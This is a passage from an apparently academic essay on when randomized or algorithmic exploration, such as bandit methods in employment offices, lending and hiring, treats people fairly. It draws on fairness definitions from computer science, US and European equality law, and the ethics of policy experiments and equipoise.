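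Dworkin's objection does not obviously apply to a private lender. Dworkin, as quoted in Marmor's *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?* (2004), asks lawmakers to make the whole body of law morally coherent, and a lender makes no laws. That doesn't justify the lender's experiment, because the argument from a single principle removes only one objection to treating people differently, and the borrower can still ask for a reason that she could accept. Peters holds that inconsistency of principle disturbs us only because it reveals that the government is treating someone unjustly. If so, the office or the lender needs a good reason in each case, and having the same reason in both is not enough.

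A profit motive doesn't settle the matter, because an experiment run for profit can still help the kind of people it is run on. A lender may grant some loans its model would refuse purely to find new customers, but if the borrowers repay, people like them can get loans later. In the interest-rate experiment, what the lender learns will probably be used against people like those it tested.

Public agencies can fail this test too. A benefits agency might try out a longer application form to see how much money it saves when eligible people give up. The agency pays benefits on the principle that eligible people should have them, but in this experiment it counts as a success when they go without. Dworkin's objection applies in full here, although the conflict is between the experiment and the programme rather than between the two forms. A tax authority that audits some returns at random to learn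 who evades tax is different. The people it audits gain nothing, but the authority is learning how to do its job, which is to collect tax from everyone who owes it. The appeal to learning therefore works for a public body when the knowledge serves its purpose in dealing with these people.

### Similar people, similar odds

Computer scientists have turned the like-cases principle into conditions that a program can satisfy or break. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the best-known one. For any two people x and y, it requires

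D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M(x) is the set of probabilities that the system assigns to each possible outcome for person x, and D measures how far apart two of these sets are. The number d(x, y) measures how different two people are for the purposes of the decision, from 0 if they are alike in every relevant way to 1. With two programmes, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of going to B. If two jobseekers are 0.1 apart and one has a 20% chance of B, the other's chance must lie between 10% and 30%.

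Someone has to decide which differences between cases count. Dwork and colleagues regard this as one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They want the measure of similarity to be public and open to argument, and they expect that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organization would propose it.

A lottery with the same odds for everyone always meets the condition, as they point out. The condition is a mathematical form of ex ante equality and has the same limits. It allows the office to send one jobseeker in sixty to B by lot, but it would also allow a lottery that left half of all jobseekers with no programme, because it only concerns how people are treated relative to one another.

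Adaptive assignment can break the condition when people arrive at different times. If the chance of getting B falls from 50% in March to 10% in October, two identical jobseekers who come in those months have chances that differ by 0.4, although the difference between the people is 0. Thompson sampling at least gives similar people the same chance if they arrive between the same two updates. Under UCB, two identical people who arrive consecutively can have chances of 0 and 1.

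The office could reply that it knew more in October, but that is a fact about the office, not about either jobseeker. If the date can never justify different treatment, however, the condition rules out far more than exploration. A greedy office would also break it by moving everyone from A to B after reading a convincing study from another city, since a jobseeker's chance of B would go from 0 to 1.

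Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, examine the losses such a rule would cause. In their example, a bank entering a new market knows only each applicant's age and doesn't know whether the young or the old are more likely to default. If similar people must get similar treatment whenever they apply, the size of the first loan to an 18-year-old fixes the size of every later loan to an 18-year-old, so if the first was a mistake, the bank has to keep repeating it. They prove that, except in trivial cases, regret under this rule grows in proportion to the number of applicants, so the average loss per decision never shrinks towards zero.

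They propose a one-way rule called fairness-in-hindsight, under which a person may be treated better than a similar person who came earlier, but not worse. The bank can then start with small loans for everyone, learn who repays, and offer larger loans to those who are good risks. In a broad range of settings, regret now grows more slowly than the number of applicants. Choosing the size of the early loans is difficult. If they are tiny, nearly everybody repays and the bank learns little, but if they are large, the bank must keep making them to people it now expects to default.

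Gupta and Kamble compare their rule with legal precedent, and the rule is open to the objection Peters makes to following precedent for the sake of equality. The same small loan is acceptable if its recipient comes first and unfair if she comes second, although the order in which people arrive is accidental. The rule also assumes that everyone agrees which treatment is better, as they would about larger and smaller loans. An employment office could rank its programmes by expected placement rate, but it could then send nobody to B, at 28%, because earlier jobseekers had a 30% chance in A. The one-way rule suits a service that starts cautiously and becomes more generous, but it prevents trying something new that looks slightly worse than what people already get.

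According to Gupta and Kamble, Heidari and Krause proposed a compromise that requires similar treatment only for people who arrive within a set number of periods of each other. An office could adapt this idea by keeping its odds fixed within each month and changing them only slightly between months. People who arrived close together would then have the same or nearly the same chances, and the office could still move away from a bad programme.

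### Never favouring the worse applicant

In lending and hiring, the system chooses among people, and the like-cases principle then applies to the applicants who compete for a loan or a job. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, propose that such a system should never favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning who is better. In the simplest version there are k groups of applicants, and the system cannot distinguish between people within a group. If μ is a group's true average result and π is the probability of choosing it, then for any two groups i and j

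πᵢ > πⱼ only if μᵢ > μⱼ

The probability that this holds in every round must be at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

The system doesn't know the true averages, so it may not favour anyone until it is nearly certain who is better. UCB breaks the rule when it picks a little-known applicant who is in fact worse. A greedy system breaks it just as easily when it prefers the applicant with the better record so far and that record is mostly luck. When the system is in doubt, it can be sure of following the rule only by giving everyone the same odds. Following the rule strictly therefore requires a lot of exploration, and a lender that never explores is as likely to break it as one that does.

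Joseph and colleagues design an algorithm that keeps a confidence interval for each group, a range that very probably contains the group's true average. Groups whose intervals overlap, directly or through a chain of other groups, must have equal odds. A lender might have the records from the example in Russo and colleagues, with 600 repayments from 1,000 loans in one group, 400 from 1,000 in another and two from five in the last. With δ set at 5%, the interval for the 600-in-1,000 group runs from about 0.502 to 0.698, and the one for the 400-in-1,000 group from 0.302 to 0.498. These do not overlap, so the lender can be confident that the first group repays more often than the second. But the interval for the group with five loans covers every possible rate and overlaps with both, so all three groups must get the same odds.

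This slows learning. Ignoring logarithmic terms, the algorithm's regret over T decisions is at most of the order of √(k³T), while no algorithm, with or without the rule, can guarantee better than about √(kT). A standard method such as UCB can guarantee useful results after a number of rounds proportional to k, and the fair algorithm after a number proportional to k³. For ten groups, those numbers are 10 and 1,000, each multiplied by some constant.

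No better algorithm can avoid this. To prove it, Joseph and colleagues construct a case with k groups whose success rates climb in small steps from about one third to about two thirds, where any two neighbouring groups have a one-in-four chance of being exactly equal. More groups make the steps smaller, so the system needs on the order of k² results from a group to tell which of two neighbouring rates it has. Until then it must choose evenly among all the groups, so collecting enough results takes about k³ rounds. During that time it succeeds about half the time, while always choosing the best group would succeed about two thirds of the time.

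When the system also has information about each individual, how much the rule slows learning depends on how that information predicts results. If a weighted sum of d features predicts repayment, the time needed to learn grows only as a power of d. It grows exponentially if people repay only when they meet every condition on an unknown list, such as having a degree, a clean driving record and no earlier default. A system that doesn't have to follow the rule can learn such lists easily.

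Joseph and colleagues note that their lower bounds still hold under a milder rule, which only requires the system to give equal odds to applicants who are truly equal. The loss in performance comes from the like-cases principle itself when a designer applies it to people's true prospects rather than to the system's current evidence about them.

The rule also covers only half of what many people mean by fairness. It stops a lender from favouring a worse applicant over a better one, but allows it to treat the two alike, as the lender above must do with its 60% and 40% groups. If a better record gives someone a stronger claim to a loan, Broome would want her to have better odds.

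The rule makes sense only where the options are people. At the employment office the options are programmes A and B, and a programme has no claim to a fair chance. If the office followed the rule, it would have to send half of all jobseekers to B until it was nearly certain which programme was better. Dwork and colleagues' condition concerns the jobseekers, and the office can meet it while sending only one in sixty of them to B.

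## What does equality law allow?

If the employment office were a public agency in the United States, the woman it sent to B could sue under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". She would probably lose. For most unequal treatment, American courts apply rational-basis review, under which the government wins if the difference in treatment is rationally related to a legitimate purpose. The government doesn't have to name a relevant difference between the two people or show that this purpose was its actual one. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that any conceivable reason is enough, even if the government has no evidence for it.

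Courts are stricter when the government classifies people by race or sex, or restricts a fundamental right such as voting. They do not apply the stricter tests merely because the people affected depend on public assistance. In *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), the Supreme Court applied rational-basis review to a Maryland rule that capped welfare payments to large families, although it acknowledged that welfare concerns people's most basic needs.

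### New York's work programmes

The leading American decision on experiments with public benefits is *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 1972 the state was about to test two programmes that made people work for their welfare payments. Both applied to families receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children, which the state and federal governments funded jointly.

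Under the larger programme, recipients able to work had to register with the state employment service. If it found them no job or training within thirty days, they had to do public work that would otherwise have gone undone, for no pay beyond their benefits. The state set their hours by dividing the grant by an hourly wage, so a grant of $200 at $2 an hour would mean 100 hours. The smaller programme added some subsidized jobs at full wages and required 15-year-olds in full-time school to do paid community work.

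The state assigned people to the programmes by where they lived. The larger programme covered fourteen welfare districts in New York City and eleven other areas, with about 25% of the state's cases. The smaller one covered two counties and a welfare centre in the city, with about 2.5%. Nothing changed for recipients elsewhere. Six women sued, along with New York City and seven welfare organizations. One of the women, Hyacinth Cadogan, had spent a few mornings sorting books in the City Hall library when a court suspended the programmes.

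Chief Judge Henry Friendly, who wrote the opinion, held that the equal protection claim was not substantial under *Dandridge*, and that the state would win even under the somewhat stricter test that some scholars thought the Supreme Court was developing. He reasoned that finding out how to improve the welfare system was as legitimate a purpose as any, and that a controlled experiment was a suitable way to pursue it. Without experiments, a state could only do nothing or "plunge into statewide action". The women argued that 2.5% of cases would have been enough for the larger programme too, but Friendly left the size of the sample to the state.

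Friendly also considered Justice Robert Jackson's 1949 warning that officials who can apply a law to only a few people can escape the political retribution that would follow if they applied it to many. Friendly thought the warning did not apply to New York, because the state was trying the programmes in some areas to decide whether to use them everywhere.

The women also argued that the programmes could not work, since there were too few jobs and too few people able to do them. The Second Circuit replied that finding this out by experiment would itself be a legitimate aim. But the court did object to one penalty. A recipient who refused work and then lost at her hearing would lose thirty days of benefits, even if she agreed to comply at once. The court barred the state from imposing this penalty until its legality had been settled, so people in the experiment kept their ordinary right to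 a fair procedure.

The court ruled at an early stage, on a request to halt the programmes while the case went on, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in 1974. That year *Judicial Responsibility in Welfare Cases*, a comment in the Urban Law Annual, pointed out that the women had never denied the state's right to experiment. They objected that it had picked people by residence, which had nothing to do with the purposes of family aid. The court had instead judged the selection against the purposes of the experiment.

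The choice of purpose largely decides the case. Any experiment includes some people and excludes others, so almost any way of dividing them is rational if the purpose is learning. A lottery among jobseekers, for example, helps make a fair comparison between A and B, even though a jobseeker's lottery number is unrelated to her need for work.

### From welfare districts to single jobseekers

Rational-basis review does not become stricter when an agency assigns people one at a time. A lottery among individuals may even be easier to defend than New York's choice of districts. The state appears to have picked those districts for a mix of urban, suburban and rural areas, whereas a lottery gives everyone the same chance of being selected and produces a better comparison. The employment office's 200 people are also 1.7% of its jobseekers, a smaller share than in either New York programme.

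But *Aguayo* concerned a trial with an end date. New York had asked to run the larger programme for three years. Federal officials approved one year, made any extension depend on an evaluation of the first nine months, and could withdraw their approval at any time. Friendly relied on these limits when he held that the officials could accept weaker evidence for an experiment than for an irreversible decision. A court has less reason to accept weaker evidence for a system that explores with no end date.

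Jackson's warning also applies more strongly to software. New York State put a quarter of its cases into one programme, and the city and the welfare organizations fought it. If software sends one jobseeker in sixty to B, the people affected don't know each other and may not know about the experiment. Friendly answered Jackson's warning by saying that the state would use the results to decide what to do with everyone. An office can give the same answer if it has set a date for choosing between A and B, but not if the system just keeps exploring.

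Judge Friendly described New York's trial as designed for the good of all, including the participants. The employment office, by contrast, expects the people it sends to B to do slightly worse. A court applying rational-basis review would probably not object to a loss of two percentage points. But *Aguayo* gives little support to an agency that deliberately tests something harmful, such as a longer form meant to make eligible people give up.

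Abramowicz and colleagues also cite a 1981 note in the Yale Law Journal, which criticised the court for not saying that its ruling would hold only while the value of the programme was uncertain. An older case, *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), gives some support for such a limit. The Supreme Court said there that when a law's validity depends on certain facts, people can challenge it by showing that those facts no longer exist. But a court that accepts any conceivable reason can nearly always find one for continuing a programme, for example that the labour market may have changed.

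The limit would greatly affect an exploring system. If only 40 of the 200 people in B find work, the probability that B is the better programme falls from one half to about one in 200,000, but an epsilon-greedy system would keep sending people to B.

### Where courts distrust chance

Courts are much less tolerant when a judge or another official decides a single case by chance. Abramowicz and colleagues describe the New York judge who tossed a coin over a jail sentence and a Virginia judge who lost his post after tossing one to decide which parent would have custody over Christmas. The Virginia judge said he wanted to push the parents into settling the matter themselves, but the state's Supreme Court did not accept this. The court was also punishing him for other misconduct.

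In *Ohio Adult Parole Authority v. Woodard* (1998), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that courts might have to intervene if an official flipped a coin to decide whether to grant clemency. She based this on due process, the right to a fair procedure, rather than on equality. A coin flip would give every prisoner the same chance without the official considering any of their cases.

Abramowicz and colleagues reply that nobody learns anything from deciding one case by chance, while releasing a random selection of prisoners could show whether they reoffend more often than others. That would give the random selection a purpose, but it would not satisfy a prisoner whom the law entitles to a decision on the merits of his own case. Likewise, if the law entitled a jobseeker to an individual assessment of which programme suited her, the office could experiment only where that assessment left the choice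 open.

In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), a patrolman had stopped a car to check the driver's licence and registration without having seen anything suspicious. The Supreme Court held that such stops violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures, but it did not ban all random selection. The stops were "random" only in the sense that an officer could stop whomever he liked. The Court suggested that police could question everyone at a roadblock instead, and Justice Harry Blackmun added that they might stop every tenth car. Both methods take the choice away from the officer, as a properly run lottery does. An agency that explores by inspecting or auditing people therefore has a stronger legal position if it fixes the selection rule in advance.

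A person can also bring an equal protection claim without belonging to a disadvantaged group. When Grace Olech wanted to connect her home to the water supply in Willowbrook, Illinois, the village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for access, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court allowed her to sue as a "class of one". Such a claimant must show that the government intentionally treated her differently from similarly situated people and had no rational basis for doing so.

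The jobseeker in B can easily show that she was treated differently, because the office did it on purpose and kept a record. It is harder for her to show that the difference had no rational basis, because learning about B is a rational basis while the office is uncertain about it. Her claim becomes much stronger if the office has stopped looking at the results or knows that B is worse.

*Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) may shield some decisions from class-of-one claims. The Supreme Court held that public employees cannot bring such claims against their employer, because managing staff depends on many subjective, individual judgements. It compared this with a police officer who tickets one of many speeding drivers. The driver can't complain merely because the officer let the others go. Lower courts have since applied similar reasoning to some decisions by police and prosecutors.

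Software could weaken this defence. The Court distinguished Olech's case partly because there was a clear standard for judging how the village had treated her. A caseworker who sends one client to A and another to B can say that she used her judgement. An exploring system stores each person's estimated chances, the option it rated best and the option it chose, so its log records the departure from the standard. The office would have to justify the experiment itself and could not rely on discretion.

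### Exploration bonuses based on race or sex

When an upper confidence bound (UCB) system chooses among people, it may give an uncertainty bonus to members of a group it has little data on. If the group is defined by race, two applicants with identical qualifications will get different scores because of their race.

Suppose an employer plans 10,000 decisions and has interviewed 3,600 people from one racial group and 400 from another. Under the standard formula, an applicant from the first group gets a bonus of

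√(2 log 10,000 / 3,600) ≈ 0.07

and one from the second group gets 0.21. The applicant from the smaller group will come out ahead even if her predicted chance of success is up to 14 points lower.

If a government did this, a court would apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it needs the racial classification to achieve a compelling interest. The Supreme Court applied that test in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) and struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It found the universities' goals too vague for a court to measure, and objected that their programmes had no logical end point. An exploration bonus is less open to both objections, because its goal is a more accurate estimate and it shrinks automatically as the data accumulate.

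It would still probably fail. The Court said that where places are limited, giving some applicants an advantage because of race disadvantages the others. The same is true of interviews. The Court also said that, outside higher education, its precedents had recognized only two interests strong enough to justify treating people differently by race: remedying specific past discrimination that broke the law, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot. Making better predictions is not one of them. A federal appeals court did accept a research purpose in *Hunter v. Regents of the University of California* (1999), where a laboratory school at UCLA considered race in admissions so that its researchers could study a diverse group of children. A court today seems unlikely to decide that case the same way.

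Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to classifications by sex. The government needs an "exceedingly persuasive justification", and the classification must be substantially related to an important aim. An employment office might meet this test if it had good evidence that B affects women differently from men and needed separate results for each. It would have more trouble justifying a lower chance of A for every woman merely because it had fewer records on women.

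Private employers are not subject to the Equal Protection Clause, but Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to discriminate by race or sex and has no general exception for decisions made in order to learn. Since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests by race or sex. If a court regards a prediction about an applicant as a test, a bonus added to the predicted score looks very much like such an adjustment.

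Two recent decisions make it easier for people who lose from such a bonus to sue. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a discriminatory transfer needs to show only "some harm", not significant harm. An employer that explores by moving staff between jobs therefore can't defend itself by arguing that each person loses only a little. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than others. A white applicant who loses an interview because of a race-based bonus can therefore sue on the same terms as a Black applicant.

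An employer can avoid using race directly by rewarding other unusual characteristics, such as a little-known college. In the hiring study by Li and colleagues, this still made the group selected for interviews more diverse. This approach is also easier to defend legally. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld a selective school's new admissions policy, which reserved places for the best applicants from each local middle school. The policy did not use applicants' race, although the school board had wanted a more diverse intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. An employer that deliberately used a college as a stand-in for race would still be taking a serious legal risk.

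Exploration may even help an employer facing a disparate-impact claim, which alleges that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group more than others. Under Title VII, applicants can win such a case by identifying an equally good but less harmful practice that the employer refuses to adopt. Applicants shut out by a greedy algorithm might point to a race-blind algorithm that explores. However, an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money. Neither step changed Title VII, so applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

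### Objective criteria and limited trials in Europe

European Union law puts more of the burden on the government. The main case is the European Court of Justice's *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre* (2008), in which steel companies challenged the EU's emissions trading scheme. The scheme required them to hold a permit and surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, but did not cover the chemical and aluminium industries.

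The Court first asked whether the industries were comparable in light of the scheme's purpose, and found that they were because all of them emitted greenhouse gases. The Commission argued that the scheme would not necessarily cost the steel companies money, but the Court held that extra legal obligations were enough to put them at a disadvantage. The difference in treatment therefore had to be justified, which meant that it had to rest on an objective and reasonable criterion, serve a lawful aim and be proportionate to that aim. The legislature has to demonstrate this and give the Court the information to check it, whereas an American agency under rational-basis review can rely on a reason that someone thinks of later.

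The EU institutions had such information. The chemical industry had about 34,000 installations, compared with about 10,000 in the whole scheme, so including it could have overwhelmed a new system. Aluminium belonged to a sector that emitted 16.2 million tonnes a year, compared with 174.8 million for steel. The European Court of Justice accepted these reasons and held that a legislature may introduce a complex system step by step and learn from experience. But the legislature must choose where to start by objective criteria, based on the scientific information available at the time, and must review its choice at reasonable intervals.

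The Court was not very demanding in practice. The steel companies pointed out that the scheme included the paper industry, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than the excluded sector that contained aluminium. The Court upheld the exclusion without answering this point.

The employment office could meet much of this test. It could show its estimates for A and B, explain why it needs 200 people, and set a date for review. It is less clear whether a lottery counts as an objective criterion. The emissions scheme started with steel because of facts about the steel industry, but no fact about the woman in B explains why she is there. The office's best argument is that it needs a comparison free of other differences between people, and that chance is the most reliable way to get one. The judgment does not settle whether that is enough. It also concerned a legislature, which has wide discretion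 over political, economic and social choices, and a local office should not count on having the same discretion.

France amended its constitution in March 2003 to let laws and regulations include experimental provisions "for a limited purpose and duration" (Article 37-1). According to a document of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, strict application of the equality principle had been the main obstacle to experiments. In 2004, France's constitutional court accepted that experiments under the new article may depart from equality before the law if they are meant to prepare for possible general adoption. Parliament must define their purpose and conditions with sufficient precision.

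The same amendment allowed local authorities to depart from national rules on a trial basis. The Conseil constitutionnel's ruling *Loi organique relative à l'expérimentation par les collectivités territoriales* (2003) quotes an exception in Article 72, under which local authorities may not experiment where the essential conditions for exercising a public freedom or a constitutional right are at stake. This exception applies however much the authorities might learn from the experiment.

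Local authorities have rarely used the power. A committee of the Assemblée nationale heard in 2021 that there had been only four such experiments since 2003. Until that year, parliament had to either extend the tested rules to the whole country or abandon them. A reform in 2021 gave it four options, including a longer trial and keeping the rules in only some places. This is more practical, but it makes it easier for an experiment's unequal treatment to become permanent.

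In Finland, a parliamentary committee checks whether bills comply with the constitution. In 2016 it examined a plan to pay a basic income to 2,000 unemployed people. The benefits agency would choose them at random, and they could not refuse. The Finnish constitution allows different treatment only for an acceptable reason. The committee has long held that gaining experience of a possible reform can be such a reason, within limits, and it allowed the trial under a dedicated Act of Parliament that restricted it to two years. The participants also had little to lose, because the payment of €560 a month roughly matched the basic unemployment benefit and they kept it if they found work.

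### Who may decide to experiment?

Before equality became a legal obstacle for New York, federal officials told the state that its 1971 work requirement conflicted with federal law and that the programme could not receive federal money. The trials went ahead only because another provision let the officials waive the usual rules for experimental projects, as far and for as long as necessary.

The state's own authority to run the trial was less certain. The Second Circuit noted that New York's legislature seemed to have approved the larger programme for the whole state without mentioning a trial in selected districts. Nobody had raised the point, so the court assumed that the power to run a programme everywhere included the power to try it in some places. That assumption is reasonable for many laws, but it would not help an employment office that was legally required to send each jobseeker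 to the most suitable programme, because the office would break that requirement each time it explored.

Abramowicz and colleagues think that American agencies can usually experiment without a special mandate if both policies being compared are lawful. The agency would publish its plan, invite comments and give reasons that a court could review. They wrote this in 2011, when courts generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so an agency that relies on a vague statute for its power to experiment now has to persuade a judge that the statute grants that power.

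Using an algorithm also raises the question of who makes the decision. If an official decides to send one jobseeker in sixty to B for a year, and a program draws the names, the official has made every choice that matters. With Thompson sampling or UCB, the official chooses a method, and the system then determines how many people go to B and when to stop sending them. The official may not know in advance whether that will be 200 people or 1,500.

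American law has no general rule on this, and the nearest guidance concerns delegation to people. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that agencies may normally delegate decisions to their own subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has authorized it. An office that lets a software supplier set the size of the exploration bonus comes uncomfortably close to delegating a decision to an outsider without that authorization.

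Germany has a stricter rule. Its federal Administrative Procedure Act allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Exploration normally requires discretion because it means choosing between options that the law leaves open. Under this general rule, an official would therefore have to make the final choice. Separate, looser rules apply to taxes and social benefits.

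France's constitutional court held in a 2018 ruling on data protection that public authorities may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and approval of the body responsible for it. A bandit algorithm that changes the odds after every result revises its rules in this way. An office could comply by keeping the odds fixed for a month at a time and having an official examine the results and approve any change, provided that the official understood the system well enough to reject one.

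## When is it fair to assign people at random?

An experiment can be lawful and still treat people unfairly. In *Aguayo*, the court asked whether New York had a legitimate reason to experiment, not what the state owed each family. Doctors have faced the second question for half a century, because they still have duties to each patient they enter in a trial.

Picchio (2025), in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, traces the debate to a dilemma. A doctor has a duty to recommend the treatment that the profession accepts as effective. If she thinks treatment A is better than treatment B, she seems to break this duty by entering a patient in a trial that may give him B. In 1974 Charles Fried proposed that a doctor may assign patients at random only if she is genuinely uncertain which treatment is better, a state called equipoise. Commentators took him to mean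 that she must think each treatment exactly 50% likely to be better. Few doctors are so evenly balanced, and those who are would start to favor one treatment after the first few results, long before the trial had produced a reliable answer.

In 1987 Benjamin Freedman argued that a trial should depend on uncertainty within the profession rather than in the individual doctor's mind. His principle of clinical equipoise allows a trial to begin when there is "honest, professional disagreement among expert clinicians" about which treatment to prefer. A doctor who favours A can then enrol her patients in the trial because she knows that competent colleagues favour B. Freedman also required that the trial, if successful, be likely to settle the disagreement, which rules out trials too small to convince anyone.

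### What governments owe

Economists who evaluate an employment office's programmes have no patients. In *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs*, MacKay (2018) asks who has a duty like a doctor's when a randomized controlled trial (RCT) tests a public programme. The philosopher Rebecca Kukla had assigned the duty to researchers because she held that everyone owes others justice. MacKay thinks this asks too much of individuals, who don't have to supply everything that other people are entitled to. But governments do have duties of this kind, and they run, fund or authorize most policy trials.

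MacKay (2020), in *Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization*, develops the argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Governments owe their residents certain outcomes, such as basic health care, schooling and a minimum standard of living.
2. To achieve them, governments must use policies that have evidence behind them, respect people's rights and leave enough money for the other outcomes.
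3. Residents therefore have a claim to the most effective policy that meets these conditions.
4. An agency respects this claim as long as it has no sufficiently strong reason to think that it is giving someone anything worse.
5. It has no such reason while experts reasonably disagree about how the options in the trial compare with each other and with that policy.

In this state of policy equipoise, the agency may assign people at random without treating anyone unfairly.

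The third premise sets the baseline, which MacKay calls the best proven attainable policy. This is often the existing policy, because an alternative must be known to work better in that place and the government must be able to keep paying for it. At the employment office, the baseline would be programme A.

But an agency can't use its own failures as the baseline for judging whether a trial is fair. MacKay imagines a trial in North Carolina at a time when the state had declined to expand Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state assigns uninsured residents at random to either no insurance or a bare-bones plan. Nobody would be worse off than before, but the trial would still wrong the participants, because the state had the power and the money to offer them Medicaid, which was known to be better than no insurance.

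An agency has more freedom to assign people at random when it lacks the power to adopt the better policy. In 2011 the US Department of Agriculture chose 7,500 people on food assistance in Massachusetts at random and gave them an extra 30 cents for every dollar of benefits they spent on fruit and vegetables. MacKay assumes for the sake of argument that food benefits were unjustly low, but only Congress could raise them. The department therefore did no further wrong by comparing the incentive with ordinary benefits, as long as experts were uncertain which would work better.

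One objection is that a trial gives some people the policy that turns out worse, while giving everyone the same policy treats them equally. MacKay answers with an example in which two policies are each expected, on present evidence, to produce an average result of 6, but one actually produces 8 and the other 6. Someone who would rather impose the policy that produces 6 on everyone than run a trial prefers an option that makes some people worse off and nobody better off.

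The fairness of a trial depends heavily on the baseline, meaning the policy people are owed, as New York City's Homebase programme shows. Homebase helps households at risk of homelessness with rent arrears, moving costs and legal problems. In a 2010 trial, the city enrolled 415 households and refused help to 207 of them. The programme already turned away about 1,500 households a year for lack of money and helped about 5,500, so the trial did not reduce the number it helped. According to MacKay's 2018 paper, the trial was fair if Homebase was not the policy these households were owed, for instance because the city could not afford it for everyone. If the evidence for Homebase was already strong and the shortage came from an unjust budget, the city wronged them.

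To apply the argument, someone must therefore decide what a just government would pay for and how strong the evidence must be before experts can no longer reasonably disagree. MacKay acknowledges leaving both questions open. The second matters most for an exploring system, because its evidence changes with every result.

### The price of a bed net

Picchio defends policy equipoise with an experiment that looks shocking at first. In 2007 the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas varied the price that pregnant women in Kenya paid for insecticide-treated mosquito nets. Sixteen clinics offered the nets free or at subsidies of at least 90%, and four control clinics had none, even though the nets were already known to protect people against malaria.

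Picchio replies that experts disagreed about whether the nets should be free. Jeffrey Sachs wanted to give them away, while William Easterly thought that people would be more likely to use them if they had paid something. The World Health Organization took Sachs's view, and Population Services International, a large health charity, took Easterly's. The experiment found that more women took and used the nets when they were free, and this later influenced the Kenyan government's decision to provide them free to pregnant women. Picchio argues that the government did not treat the women unfairly, because nobody knew beforehand which pricing policy it owed them.

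This defence works for the sixteen clinics but not for the four control clinics. Sachs and Easterly disagreed about whether nets should be free or cheap, and neither position supports giving women no subsidized nets. The control clinics need a different justification, such as a shortage of nets.

In the 2018 paper, MacKay treated equipoise as a condition that every justice-related policy trial must meet, but by 2020 he regarded it as only one way to justify random assignment. Picchio prefers the later version because governments sometimes have good reasons to study a policy they already know to be better, for example to find out what it costs or why it works. He adds Freedman's requirement that the trial be able to settle the disagreement. Even then, equipoise shows only that the assignment is fair, not that the risks are acceptable or that people have consented.

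The argument also doesn't transfer easily to a private lender or employer, because Picchio bases a government's special duties on its power to coerce, which companies and charities mostly lack. They may have other duties to the people they deal with, but we can't infer those duties from a disagreement about public policy. Government officials who help with a private experiment still have their official duties.

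### When everyone knows which option is better

Some trials go ahead without equipoise. *Public Policy Experiments Without Equipoise* (MacKay and Cohn, 2023) discusses a Zambian programme that paid about $12 a month to families with a child under five. Earlier research had shown that such payments improve food security and school enrolment, but the ministry could not afford to pay every eligible family at once. Researchers therefore randomized who would be paid first and who would wait.

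The shortage might have justified making some families wait, but the remaining questions, such as how the money affected a family's work, would not have. MacKay and Cohn allow a lottery for a scarce benefit under four conditions. The agency must be unable to divide the benefit sensibly. The people in the draw must have equally strong claims to it, and stronger claims than anyone outside the draw. Nobody may wait longer than the real shortage requires. If more money had arrived early, the ministry should have paid the waiting families at once, even if doing so ruined the study. 3ie, an organization that promotes evaluations of development programmes, advises research teams to plan for this possibility before they start.

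The condition that people have equal claims is easy to violate. Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment, randomly assigned about 4,600 low-income families to different kinds of housing voucher or to none. The authorities probably knew which families spent most of their income on rent or lived in substandard housing. MacKay and Cohn argue that if the authorities could have used this information, the families in greatest need should have been given priority. Like Hooker, they reject Broome's weighted lotteries.

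They treat a benefit differently when nobody has a claim to it. Ontario offered some low-income residents up to $16,989 a year, when ordinary support for a single person was at most $8,472. Because the province did not know whether it could afford this for everyone, it did not owe anyone the higher payment and could choose recipients by lot to learn about the policy. A lender that grants loans to a random selection of people its model would refuse is in a similar position, if those people have no claim to a loan and can bear the risk of taking one.

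The economist Martin Ravallion objects on a World Bank blog that scarcity is "clearly not the main reason" why researchers randomize. Governments hardly ever allocate a full-scale programme by lottery. An agency that can choose recipients at random can also choose them in other ways, and if it knows who would benefit most, using that knowledge is fairer. Ravallion suggests selecting the people most likely to benefit and randomizing only among them. Even this may not be enough, because villagers often know who is in need when the evaluator does not, and the evaluator's ignorance is then a poor excuse.

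A lottery that meets MacKay and Cohn's four conditions is fair even if the agency runs it mainly to learn. But the motive matters in practice, because an agency that wants a control group has a reason not to look hard for more money.

None of this helps the employment office much, because programme A has room for everyone. If A had only 11,800 places for the year's 12,000 jobseekers, the office would have to send 200 people elsewhere anyway. It could choose them by lot from those with equal claims, send them to B, and learn about B without making anyone worse off than the shortage would.

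### Can the benefits outweigh the unfairness?

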